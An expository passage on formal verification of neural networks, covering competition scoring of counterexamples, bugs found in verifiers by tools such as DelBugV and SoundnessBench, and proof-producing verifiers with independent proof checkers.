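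Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property.

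### Errors in verifiers

Bugs in a verifier can also make its answer wrong. Running the network on the claimed counterexample easily exposes a false "refuted". *DelBugV* (2023) uses this check to settle disagreements between two verifiers. If the counterexample is real, the verifier that answered "proved" is faulty; otherwise, the other one is.

A false "proved" is harder to notice, because there may be no counterexample to check. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 counterexamples planted in networks trained to resist standard attacks. Any verifier that reports "proved" on a problem with a planted counterexample must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

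The competition's error counts miss some mistakes for the same reason. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "proved" normally counts as an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026 with no recorded wrong answers. This is impressive for a new tool, but it doesn't rule out undetected errors.

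### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers now return a proof with the answer, and a much simpler program can check the proof. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with multipliers from Farkas' lemma, which show that the branch's constraints contradict each other. The checker goes through the tree and does the arithmetic without searching. If a check fails, the user gets a warning, but the property may still be true, with the error only in the proof.

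These proofs can be very large. A single input can disprove a property, but nobody knows how to give every true property a short proof. Doing so would show that NP = coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by removing stored intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proofs in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. A proof split at a hidden layer could work similarly. The checker would need a proof for each half and would have to confirm that both use the same σ and weights from the same network. For a template, it would also have to check that the box from the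 prefix lies inside the template.

The checker can have errors too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Marabou's checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network proofs that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Newer solvers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce proofs that such a checker could check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "proved" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

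Even a checked proof may not hold for the original network, because verifiers usually analyse an exported copy, which can behave differently if, for example, it pads the edges of a picture differently. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to check certificates from outside verifiers. The proofs don't cover the code that runs on GPUs, so users still have to trust it.
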